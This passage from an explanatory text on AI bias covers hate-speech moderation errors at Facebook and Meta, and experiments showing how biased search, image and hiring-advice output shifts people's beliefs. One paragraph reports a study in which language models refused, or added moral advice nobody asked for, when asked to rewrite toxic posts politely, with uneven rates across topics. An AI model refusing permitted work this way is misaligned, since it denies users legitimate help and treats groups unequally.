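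High scores on HateCheck may also be a poor guide to performance on real posts. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, found that existing moderation models averaged 0.92 out of 1 on machine-written sentences modelled on HateCheck. On a collection of posts labelled by people, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. Mistakes in the labels explain some of that drop. One tweet from Davidson's data, about eating yellow snow as a child, is labelled unsafe.

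Wang and Song cite *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), in which Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes found that language models often label the same text differently, and that they disagree more about some groups than about others. A platform that switches models may therefore change which groups it protects, even if its written rules stay the same.

Some language models refuse to process hateful text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine mostly older models to rewrite toxic posts politely. The models refused or added moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers divided each topic's share of the refusals by its share of all the posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. This was not a swap test, and more toxic posts drew more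 refusals, so some topics may have had higher ratios simply because their posts used harsher language. The low ratio for gender nevertheless fits the finding that several models treat hatred of women as less serious.

### One threshold, two errors

Removing too much affects the people who write posts, while removing too little affects the people whom posts attack. Black users can suffer from both, if a classifier removes their harmless posts and leaves up racist abuse against them. For a threshold *t*, the two error rates are

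false-positive rate = P(score ≥ t | acceptable post by the group)

false-negative rate = P(score < t | abusive post against the group)

Raising the threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but leaves more abuse online. The classifier in the earlier example removes 400 of 10,000 acceptable posts from group A and 800 of 10,000 from group B. Suppose it also misses 200 of 1,000 abusive posts against group B, and that the scores of each kind of post follow bell curves of the same width. To reduce wrongful removals from group B to 400, the platform would have to raise the threshold until the classifier missed about 310 of the abusive posts. Wrongful removals from group A would also fall, to about 180, so group B would still lose more than twice as many acceptable posts as group A.

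A higher threshold for posts in African American English could equalise the rates at which harmless posts are wrongly flagged across dialects, without missing more abuse in other dialects. But the platform would have to guess each author's dialect, which is a proxy for race, and it would miss more abuse written in African American English. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless posts from abusive ones could reduce both errors. For reclaimed slurs, this probably requires information about who is speaking to whom, which Perspective did not use.

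Language models can take such context into account, but changing their perspective can simply replace one kind of error with the other. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini classified 1,200 statements about six groups while playing either a member of the group or an outsider, for example a Muslim or a Catholic. As members, the models generally missed less hate speech but flagged more harmless statements, and their classifications matched the human labels better overall. An assigned role can't show how real Muslims would judge the statements, and a model may play the role according to a stereotype.

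## Moderation rules and their enforcement on platforms

A classifier only estimates whether a post breaks a rule. The platform's staff write the rule, keep lists of banned organisations, decide which languages get a classifier, and hire the people who review doubtful posts. On Facebook, moderation of a post usually begins when software or another user flags it. The software may remove the post at once, or a reviewer may decide within seconds. If the post is removed, its author gets a strike, a mark against the account that can lead to restrictions, and may be able to appeal. Any of these steps can disadvantage a group, even if the classifier makes no errors.

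### Protected categories

In *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) described internal documents that Facebook used to train its reviewers. According to one slide, the rules protected white men but not female drivers or Black children.

Facebook deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only when they targeted people by a protected category. The categories were race, sex, gender identity, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. A group defined by several traits had full protection only if every trait was on the list:

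protected(group) = p(trait 1) × p(trait 2) × …

Here *p* is 1 for a listed trait and 0 for any other. White men score 1 × 1 = 1. Black children score 1 × 0 = 0 because age was not on the list, as ProPublica, which had published the documents, explained in a later article.

Facebook's rule protected whole racial and religious groups but not subsets of them. It would have passed a test that swapped one race for another, since it left white children as unprotected as Black children. In practice, it favoured people who attacked part of a group over people who criticised the whole. When the US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, Facebook left the post up because it named only a subset of Muslims. When the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for seven days. Anyone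 could avoid deletion by adding a qualifying word, but people who write about racism often mean white people in general.

The rules also gave migrants partial protection, so users could call them "filthy" but not "filth". A person familiar with the decision said Facebook left subsets unprotected because some, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and because it allowed speech by default. The law professor Danielle Citron said such colour-blind rules protect "the people who least need it". Facebook said its goal was to apply consistent standards worldwide, and Monika Bickert, then its head of policy, accepted that outcomes would not always be perfect.

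The two posts show how the rule worked but not how often it favoured one side. The training slide is better evidence, because it was meant to guide every reviewer. Later versions of the rules protect age when a post mentions it together with another protected trait, so the answer about Black children no longer applies.

### Ranking hate speech by harm

Facebook's researchers came to doubt that the company should treat attacks on all groups alike. In 2019 they asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021. Of the ten examples users rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and the others were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected objections from executives, so they had visited white conservatives in Southern states, and the findings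 held up in that group.

A document from April 2020 estimated that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal on Facebook expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior, though the period it covers is unclear. One reason was that mild insults such as "men are pigs" are common. Another was that Facebook did not let its moderation software delete many slurs automatically, because the software could not tell hostile uses from friendly ones. This protected people who use reclaimed slurs, but it also left slurs against them online.

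Facebook's published figures could not reveal the problem. In 2019 it said that its software caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. Such a figure is

proactive rate = hateful posts the software found first / all hateful posts Facebook acted on

If the software finds 800 hateful posts and users report another 200, the share found by software is 80%, whether the site contains 1,000 hateful posts or 10,000. The share is also the same whether the 800 posts attack Black people or men.

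The researchers proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups at first: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete threats of violence against anyone, and users could still report other attacks. In February 2020 Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan. A document prepared for Kaplan warned that some "conservative partners" might object. Facebook said Kaplan was concerned that the software would no longer delete some kinds of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior.

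That objection had some merit, whatever its motive, because women and Mexicans were both targets in the ten worst examples. A worldwide list of vulnerable groups also cannot account for differences between countries, a problem the documents do not seem to address. Hindus are the majority in India and a minority in Bangladesh, so the list will be wrong in one of the two countries whether it includes or omits them.

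The executives did agree to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. This meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). The change should have helped Black users who lost posts about racism, some of whom had started writing "wipipo" for "white people". But deleting fewer mild insults does not by itself find more of the severe ones, and some Black users said that removals were increasing even as the project began.

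Facebook had also commissioned a civil rights audit. Laura Murphy, who led it, said the company told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. The internal documents show that it had collected at least some such data.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. On the advice of the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its decisions, the company hired the consultancy BSR to check whether it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias.

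BSR's September 2022 report found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software found far more suspected violations in Arabic. Even a perfect Arabic classifier would have produced unequal treatment, because it would have removed incitement in Arabic at once while similar posts in Hebrew stayed up until someone reported them. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the preceding weeks.

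Human reviewers also made errors. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as usual, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. Posts in Palestinian Arabic may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Because Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, BSR thought it likely that the Arabic classifiers had learned the same mistakes. Wrongful removals also left strikes on accounts, which could make their later posts less visible. The strikes remained if the user did not appeal.

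One of the worst errors came from a manually edited blocklist, not a classifier. A worker at an outside contractor for Meta copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to the blocklist. Instagram users mostly used the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered days earlier. Meta hid the hashtag from search results when people most wanted to discuss the mosque.

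BSR found no sign that Meta or its employees had meant to harm any group. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that policies that appeared neutral affected some people differently. The review also found that Meta had failed to remove antisemitic posts and incitement against Israelis.

BSR had no figures on how many posts in each language broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more that month, or broke the rules more often, Meta would have removed more of their posts per user even if its systems worked equally well in each language. BSR also relied on data from Meta, which had paid for the review, and BSR did not publish the error rates. Its account of the missing classifier and the blocklist depends much less on those numbers.

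In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to carrying out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of four others, without accepting the findings. By then, it had launched a Hebrew classifier and required internal experts to approve new blocklist terms. In November 2024, it began sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know each post's dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as complete and one as in progress.

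Meta declined to track how much hate speech attacks particular groups, such as Muslims or Jews. In 2022 it said that this was hard to measure and risked profiling. In 2025 it cited limited resources and other priorities. Without these figures, neither Meta nor outsiders can tell whether its moderation misses more hate speech against one religious group than another.

### Banned organisations and the word "shaheed"

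Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals relies heavily on US government terrorist lists. BSR notes that terrorist lists worldwide focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on the American list and also governed Gaza, but the policy had no exception for praising what it did as a government. Penalties under the policy are especially steep, so Palestinians risked harsher punishment than Israelis for ordinary political talk. Civil society groups told BSR that the list omitted some violent Israeli extremists.

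The policy's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" affected people far beyond this conflict. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who dies in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and some Muslim communities use it as a given name. Meta treated every use of the word for a person on its list as praise and removed the post, even if it was a news report. The company told the Oversight Board that the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta had begun reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a new one.

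Better detection could not have solved this problem, because a classifier that recognised every banned use of "shaheed" would have removed even more news reports and tributes. In March 2024 Meta's Oversight Board called the ban disproportionate and said it mostly affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word. The Board accepted that extremists use "shaheed" to glorify killers. It recommended removing a post with a banned use of the word only if the post also showed a weapon, stated an intention to use or carry one, referred to an event on Meta's list, or broke another rule. Exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation would still apply.

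Meta agreed later that year to end the ban. According to the Oversight Board, Meta accepted five of seven recommendations in full and two in part. The Board still wanted Meta to be more open about how it compiles its list and checks the accuracy of enforcement.

### What collected complaints can show

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military campaign in Gaza, Human Rights Watch asked social media users in English, Arabic and Hebrew to send evidence of censorship of any viewpoint. Its December 2023 report analysed 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram. In 1,049 of them, Meta had removed or restricted peaceful support for Palestine, and in one it had removed support for Israel.

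These numbers do not show that Meta was a thousand times more likely to censor one side. The number of complaints from a group depends on several things:

complaints = posts × rate of wrongful removal × chance that the author sends in a case

Suppose Meta wrongly removes 1% of each side's posts. If one side writes a million posts and a tenth of its affected authors respond to the call, the researchers receive 1,000 complaints from that side. If the other side writes 50,000 posts and a fiftieth of its affected authors respond, they receive 10. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Equal treatment could produce a ratio of 1,049 to 1 only if the sides differed greatly in how much they posted and reported, but the researchers can't rule that out from the cases they collected.

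The cases are better evidence of how the system fails. Meta most often cited its spam rules, including for comments such as "Ceasefire Now". It removed a picture of a dead man holding his dead daughter as nudity or sexual activity, although both were clothed. It also removed hundreds of posts that merely mentioned Hamas. Instagram's translation software translated some profiles containing the word "Palestinian", a flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God" as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta apologised and called this a bug. The error fits the association between Muslims and terrorism that researchers have found in language models, though Meta did not explain the cause.

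Governments can also flag posts. According to media reports, Israel's Cyber Unit had sent platforms 9,500 removal requests by mid-November 2023, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and the platforms complied with 94%. In these requests, officials claim that a post breaks the platform's own rules, so the requests bypass the courts, and Meta does not tell users that a government was involved. As of its 2025 update, Meta had not completed its plan to publish the numbers.

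In over 300 of the cases, users could not appeal. An appeal system can make equal error rates unequal, because

uncorrected errors = wrongful removals × (1 − share appealed × share of appeals that succeed)

If two groups each suffer 1,000 wrongful removals and 80% of appeals succeed, a group that appeals half of its removals is left with 600 uncorrected errors, while one that can appeal only a fifth is left with 840. Publicity can work where appeals fail, as can contacts at the company, though most users have no such contacts. Facebook restored the account of Leslie Mac, a Black activist, after TechCrunch wrote about her. In July 2024 Meta's software removed a video in which Human Rights Watch accused Hamas-led groups of war crimes. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that formal appeals failed and that Meta restored the post only after an informal approach to the company.

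In response to the 2023 report, Meta called its own errors frustrating but denied deliberately and systematically suppressing a particular voice. The collected cases do not prove intent, and BSR had found none in 2021. Errors can still be systematic without being intentional, as when a policy bans praise of the authority that runs local hospitals.

### Whose posts are removed and who flags them

Surveys avoid part of the problem with collected complaints because they also include people who have had nothing removed. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) found that conservatives, transgender people and Black people in their data reported more removals of posts and accounts than other users.

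The posts that platforms removed from conservatives included misinformation, hate speech and other offensive material, which often broke the platforms' rules. Transgender users often lost posts that platforms had wrongly classed as adult content or that concerned transgender issues, and Black users often lost posts about racism. Many of the removed posts by transgender and Black users followed the rules or fell into grey areas.

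A removal rate combines two quantities:

P(removed) = P(breaks a rule) × P(removed | breaks a rule) + P(acceptable) × P(removed | acceptable)

Suppose one group breaks the rules in 5% of its posts and another in 1%, and the platform removes 80% of the rule-breaking posts from each. If it also removes 1% of the first group's acceptable posts and 4% of the second's, each group loses about 5% of its posts. But about a fifth of the removals are mistaken in the first group and more than four-fifths in the second. So conservatives can be right that platforms remove their posts more often even if the platforms apply the rules fairly. The rules themselves may still be open to dispute, particularly those on misinformation. The survey depends on what people remembered and chose to report, and some may have described their posts as more innocent than they were.

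In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (PNAS, 2024), Cinoo Lee and colleagues ran real posts from a neighbourhood social network through five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models. All five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism, and so did human users.

A platform can't correct a biased classifier simply by handing its decisions to the public, because user reports reflect what makes the majority uncomfortable. An account of racism in the neighbourhood may do that without insulting anyone. Lee and colleagues found that rewording the platform's guidelines made people less likely to flag such posts, whatever their politics. This could be much easier than retraining a classifier, though an experiment with one set of guidelines does not show how long the effect would last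 on a live platform.

### Women's bodies and the rules on nudity

Moderation software for images often scores how "racy" a picture is. Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested such tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for their Guardian article *There is no standard* (2023). The tools rated pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Pictures of pregnant women and of a medical breast examination also received high scores. In an informal test, Mauro photographed himself bare-chested, and Microsoft's tool gave the picture a raciness score of 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of his body, the score rose to 97%.

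The tool had apparently learned to treat signs that a person is a woman as evidence of sexual content. These examples do not establish an average error rate. A platform that uses such scores may also make a picture less visible without removing it, so a woman who advertises a yoga class or a clothing shop could lose customers without learning why.

Meta's rules have long barred most pictures of women's nipples while allowing men's, so reviewers must decide whether a chest belongs to a woman. Hindi (2024), writing for the University of Michigan, describes research on a case in which Instagram removed two posts showing shirtless transgender users with their nipples covered. The posts were about money for surgery. Meta restored them, and in 2023 the Oversight Board criticised the policy for relying on a binary view of gender. Better image recognition cannot settle how such a rule should apply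 to someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

### New rules and language models

In January 2025 Meta changed its rules and how it enforces them. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistaken. Meta would focus its automatic detection on severe violations such as terrorism, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. For less severe ones, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also require more certainty before removing anything.

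The higher threshold should spare some acceptable posts by Black and Palestinian users, but also miss more abuse. Waiting for reports creates more work for the targets of abuse and gives more influence to users, even though Lee and colleagues had found their flagging to be biased. A few months later, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly. It is unclear from those figures which groups gained or lost.

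The new rules, which refer to political and religious debate, also let users call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. They still bar users from saying this about people because of their race or religion. Facebook's 2017 rules treated all races and all genders alike but produced unequal results. The 2025 rules are unequal as written, since replacing "Muslims" with "gay people" in a post that calls them mentally ill changes whether it may stay up.

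Kaplan also wrote that Meta had begun using large language models as a second check before some removals. A model given the text of the policy may apply its exceptions more faithfully than an older classifier, but it may also reproduce the policy's omissions, as one model did with immigrants in Wang and Song's test.

Written rules also barely cover insults that only a small community recognises. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma, an Indigenous people, in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. The participants collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive but the majority often considered harmless, and explained what was wrong with each. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge posts with and without these explanations, which a search program retrieved and added to the prompt.

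One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, that they did not know what they were talking about. On its own, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or culturally insensitive in the post. When given the explanations, it called the post dismissive and suggested an invitation to discuss the issue. An expert from an Indigenous community considered the second answer more accurate. In another case, the model explained why "upojati", which literally means "sub-nation", offends Indigenous people, but overlooked a sexual obscenity aimed at Indigenous women in the same post.

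In a small evaluation, two experts checked ten posts, and 15 people chose the feedback they found most useful. The researchers tested the system on examples from the same collection it could search, so it may have found the existing explanation for the post it was judging. They did not report a test on harmless posts, which a system supplied only with reasons for offence might wrongly flag as offensive.

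Some examples also involve a conflict between beliefs. The statement that Hindus should not worship idols offends many Hindus, but it expresses a religious conviction that many Muslims hold. A platform that deleted it would restrict one group's speech to protect another's dignity. Mod-Guide mostly explains the objection and suggests other wording, which leaves the decision to the author.

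## How biased output changes what people believe and decide

Audits measure what appears on people's screens, but not how it affects them. Biased output fully reproduces a stereotype only if it changes what people believe or decide, and they then write, photograph or hire in ways that enter the data later systems learn from. Bias can also feed back into systems without this step, because recommenders can learn from clicks alone and developers can train models directly on generated data. A change in people's beliefs could also affect decisions made without a computer.

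A simple model shows what such a loop needs. Let *b* be the error in an average person's belief, for example 10 percentage points too many men among engineers. A system that learns from people's records produces output with an error of *g* × *b*. People who see the output move a fraction *w* of the way towards it, while everyday experience corrects a fraction *r* of their error. After one round, the error is

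b′ = b × [1 + w(g − 1) − r]

The error grows only if *w*(*g* − 1) is greater than *r*, the share of the error that experience corrects each round. If *w* is 0.1 and *g* is 1.5, the error grows by 5% a round without correction and shrinks if experience corrects more than 5% of it. If *g* is 1, the output repeats what people already think and doesn't add to the average error, although newcomers may still learn the old belief from it. Experiments on people mostly measure *w*.

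### Image search and beliefs about jobs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected Google's top 100 pictures for each of 45 occupations. The share of women in the pictures was fairly close to their share of the US workforce in those occupations, but slightly lower. For a job in which half the workers are women, about 45% of the people pictured would be women.

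In one experiment, researchers asked crowdworkers to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results with an altered share of women and immediately asked again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the new estimates. Someone who thought 30% of the workers in a job were women and then saw results with 70% women would raise the estimate by roughly 3 points. The experiment doesn't show that the effect lasted, because people gave their new estimates right after seeing the results.

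The crowdworkers' first estimates were already quite accurate, which may have limited the effect. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, instead chose four trades that most Americans don't know, including lapidary (a gem cutter) and peruker (a wig-maker). To decide how many men and women to show, they first searched Google Images for "person" in the local language in dozens of countries. In the second of two rounds, covering 52 countries, the share of men ranged from about 90% in Hungary and Turkey to about 30% in Belgium. It was higher in countries with greater gender inequality, though many other differences between countries could explain this.

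In the experiment, 130 Americans saw search results for each trade that showed either 90% or 50% men. Participants then thought a woman was more likely than a man to do the job in 31% of cases after the mostly male pictures and in 58% after the balanced ones. The 40-point difference in the pictures produced a 27-point difference in the answers, a much larger effect than Kay and colleagues found, although a forced choice between a man and a woman can exaggerate a slight leaning. Participants also chose a woman for the job more often after seeing balanced pictures. They had no other information, so it was reasonable to learn from the pictures.

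The mostly male pictures had little effect because participants already assumed that a peruker was a man. The balanced pictures caused most of the difference. In another experiment with 137 people, mostly male pictures strengthened the assumption, but pictures with 70% women had an opposite effect about three times as large. In these results, the evidence that balanced output can weaken a stereotype is at least as strong as the evidence that biased output can strengthen one.

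### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues tested whether pictures affect people more than text does. They collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 categories of people, such as nurses, bankers and neighbours, and paid 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces. For text, they measured whether each category lay closer to male or female words in word vectors trained on Google News. They scored each category in both images and text from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

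On a scale where 0 is an even gender balance and positive scores lean male, the average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. Images were more extreme for both male and female categories. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match with US labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the workforce and 0 in text. A score of 0.08 means 54% men and 0.15 means 57.5%, so the images exaggerated men's share by 3 or 4 percentage points on average.

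The gap between images and text is harder to interpret because the image score is a proportion of faces, whereas the text score is based on distances between vectors. The raw text scores ranged only from −0.42 to 0.33, so the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. They report that other methods gave the same result, but the exact size of the gap still depends on the method.

Their experiment avoided this problem, because annotators labelled the pictures and texts that participants found. It took place in March 2022 with 423 Americans. People in one group each looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded pictures, while a second group did the same with descriptions from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

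The pictures leaned towards one gender much more strongly than the texts did, by 0.42 on average. A writer can describe a doctor without mentioning gender, but a photograph usually shows it. Participants who searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 stronger than those of the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. That difference is about a seventh of the gap between the pictures and the texts. The effect was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. Even among uploads that indicated a gender, ratings were stronger after pictures (0.41) than after text (0.35).

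A stronger association isn't necessarily a mistake, since some jobs do employ mostly women or mostly men. The experiment measured how strongly people linked a job with a gender, without testing how accurate they were about the workforce. Participants also gave each rating just after choosing a picture, so the ratings may partly reflect what was fresh in their minds.

The only result measured after a delay comes from an Implicit Association Test that paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Immediately after the searches, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group but only 0.05 higher than the text group, a difference that could be due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because researchers dispute the test's reliability.

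The same team had found similar results in an earlier experiment with nearly the same design but no control group. The 2024 study used search results from 2020, but people still see skewed pictures. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named just the job.

### Learning from a biased system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested both how a system exaggerates human bias and how people respond. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of groups as sad. The bias had grown from 3 points to 15,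 a *g* of about 5.

The classifier exaggerated the lean because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When trained on correct labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it kept the lean at 3 points. When trained on random labels with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time, much as the other model labelled every cook a woman.

Fifty new participants then did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61% in the last of six blocks. People gave these answers before seeing the classifier's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers did not become more biased.

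This was partly because the classifier was more biased than the people, and partly because participants gave more weight to a machine's answers than to a person's. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When the researchers presented human answers as a machine's, the rate was 32%.

People also learned from accurate systems. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the biased one had influenced them just as much.

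The last experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, which drew a white man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. The 100 participants repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing the pictures, they chose the white man 32.4% of the time. After seeing the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, they chose him 38.2% of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the pictures made a difference of about 7 percentage points. A follow-up by the same researchers gave a similar result.

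This change was less clearly an error. Someone who knew the exact make-up of the profession and wanted to be right as often as possible would pick the largest group every time. Glickman and Sharot estimate from demographic data that white men were not the right answer, but the faces did not belong to real candidates, so no single answer was correct. Participants also knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have taken them as a hint. The researchers measured the effect soon after exposure and say how long it lasts still needs study.

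### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Many employers respond to worries about biased hiring software by having a person make the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and memberships, such as belonging to an Asian student union, indicated race.

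Anyone who rejected the unsuitable candidate had to choose either more white candidates than others or fewer. The table shows how often the simulated AI's advice favoured the white candidates and how often participants did.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
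| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately anti-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The highest figures, around 90%, occurred when the advice recommended only one side. The moderately pro-white advice is more realistic because its strength was based on tests of three real language models. Participants followed moderate advice almost exactly and resisted extreme advice only slightly.

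Participants also followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so they were mainly deferring to it rather than agreeing with its prejudice. Neither their beliefs about race and status nor their hiring experience helped to predict their choices. If a newer model favours Black candidates, as some did in résumé tests, recruiters may follow that preference too.

The design made the advice easy to follow because the four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. A recruiter might overrule it for a clearly better candidate. But near-ties must be common when a job attracts thousands of applicants, and that is where biased advice can decide the outcome unnoticed. Wilson and colleagues point out that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people amplify or correct a system's bias. Allan, Azcona and colleagues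 (2025) also studied both outcomes in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*.

Participants with a low opinion of the advice were only partly protected from its influence. Those who called it unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when it recommended only the stereotypical group, but by 49 points when it recommended only the other group. Those who called it poor still followed it in some conditions.

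Participants who took an Implicit Association Test about race and status before choosing candidates picked candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often than those who took the test afterwards. No individual comparison was statistically significant, however, so the test needs further research before it can be considered a proven remedy. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she does not want to put all the responsibility on users, because developers know the risks and must reduce the bias themselves. The team argues in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring human involvement don't solve the problem. Their results support this for cases where the person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding.

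### From people back to the data

None of these experiments tracked whether people's changed beliefs entered new training data. Glickman and Sharot came closest, but they trained their classifier on responses from people who had not yet seen its answers and did not train another on responses from the people it had influenced.

Other findings make this last step plausible. Kay and colleagues asked people to choose a picture of an occupation for an imaginary business presentation, and participants preferred one that matched the majority gender in the job. Personal blogs were the most common source of the Google images that Guilbeault and colleagues studied, so people's choices of pictures end up in search results. Hiring offers a more direct route. The screening company pymetrics trained its models on employers' current staff, so people hired on biased advice could become training examples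 for the next model.

Some evidence also suggests that people pick up a system's wording. Communications of the ACM reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. But that phrase was common long before chatbots, and picking up a system's phrases doesn't show that people also adopt its stereotypes.

People's preferences might limit how much AI-generated pictures exaggerate gender imbalances. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* reports a survey of a representative sample of Americans on what share of women such pictures should show and what they believed the real share was. If users want realistic pictures, they may reject obviously skewed ones. But they judge what is realistic by their own beliefs, which earlier pictures may have influenced. *Representativeness and face-ism*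 also cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice a skew.

The experiments used online volunteers and hypothetical decisions, and nearly all of them measured effects on the same day. Months of exposure might strengthen the effects, or experience with real colleagues might weaken them. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of a project on prolonged use, says that little is known about how AI may shape the way people perceive one another.

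The experiments described here also did not test religious stereotypes. A story about a Muslim bomber might influence readers more than a picture of a male engineer, especially readers who know no Muslims. Or readers might recognise the cliché and reject it, as Stuart Hall argued audiences can. Results about gender and occupations can't show which is more likely.

A field study could test the whole loop, but deliberately giving recruiters biased advice would harm real applicants. Instead, an employer that already uses a biased tool could correct it first in some randomly chosen offices, then compare whom each office hires and what a new model learns from each office's records.

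## Why these systems are presented as neutral

Participants in the experiments on faces and hiring often trusted a biased system. Technology companies encourage this trust by calling their systems neutral. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote to a congressional committee in 2024, "My goal is to be neutral." The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown collects these statements in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) and cites interviews with 51 Facebook employees, which found that the idea of a neutral platform was "almost like a religious tenet" in the company.

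The word "neutral" covers several different claims, and some of them are partly true.

### Mathematics, blindness and equal rules

Some people call these systems neutral because mathematics has no opinions, but people choose what the mathematics computes. The developers of the American health care program, for example, chose cost as a measure of illness. Still, a program that scores résumés doesn't dislike women, and it gives the same résumé the same score every time. Franglen wanted this consistency at St George's, and he got it.

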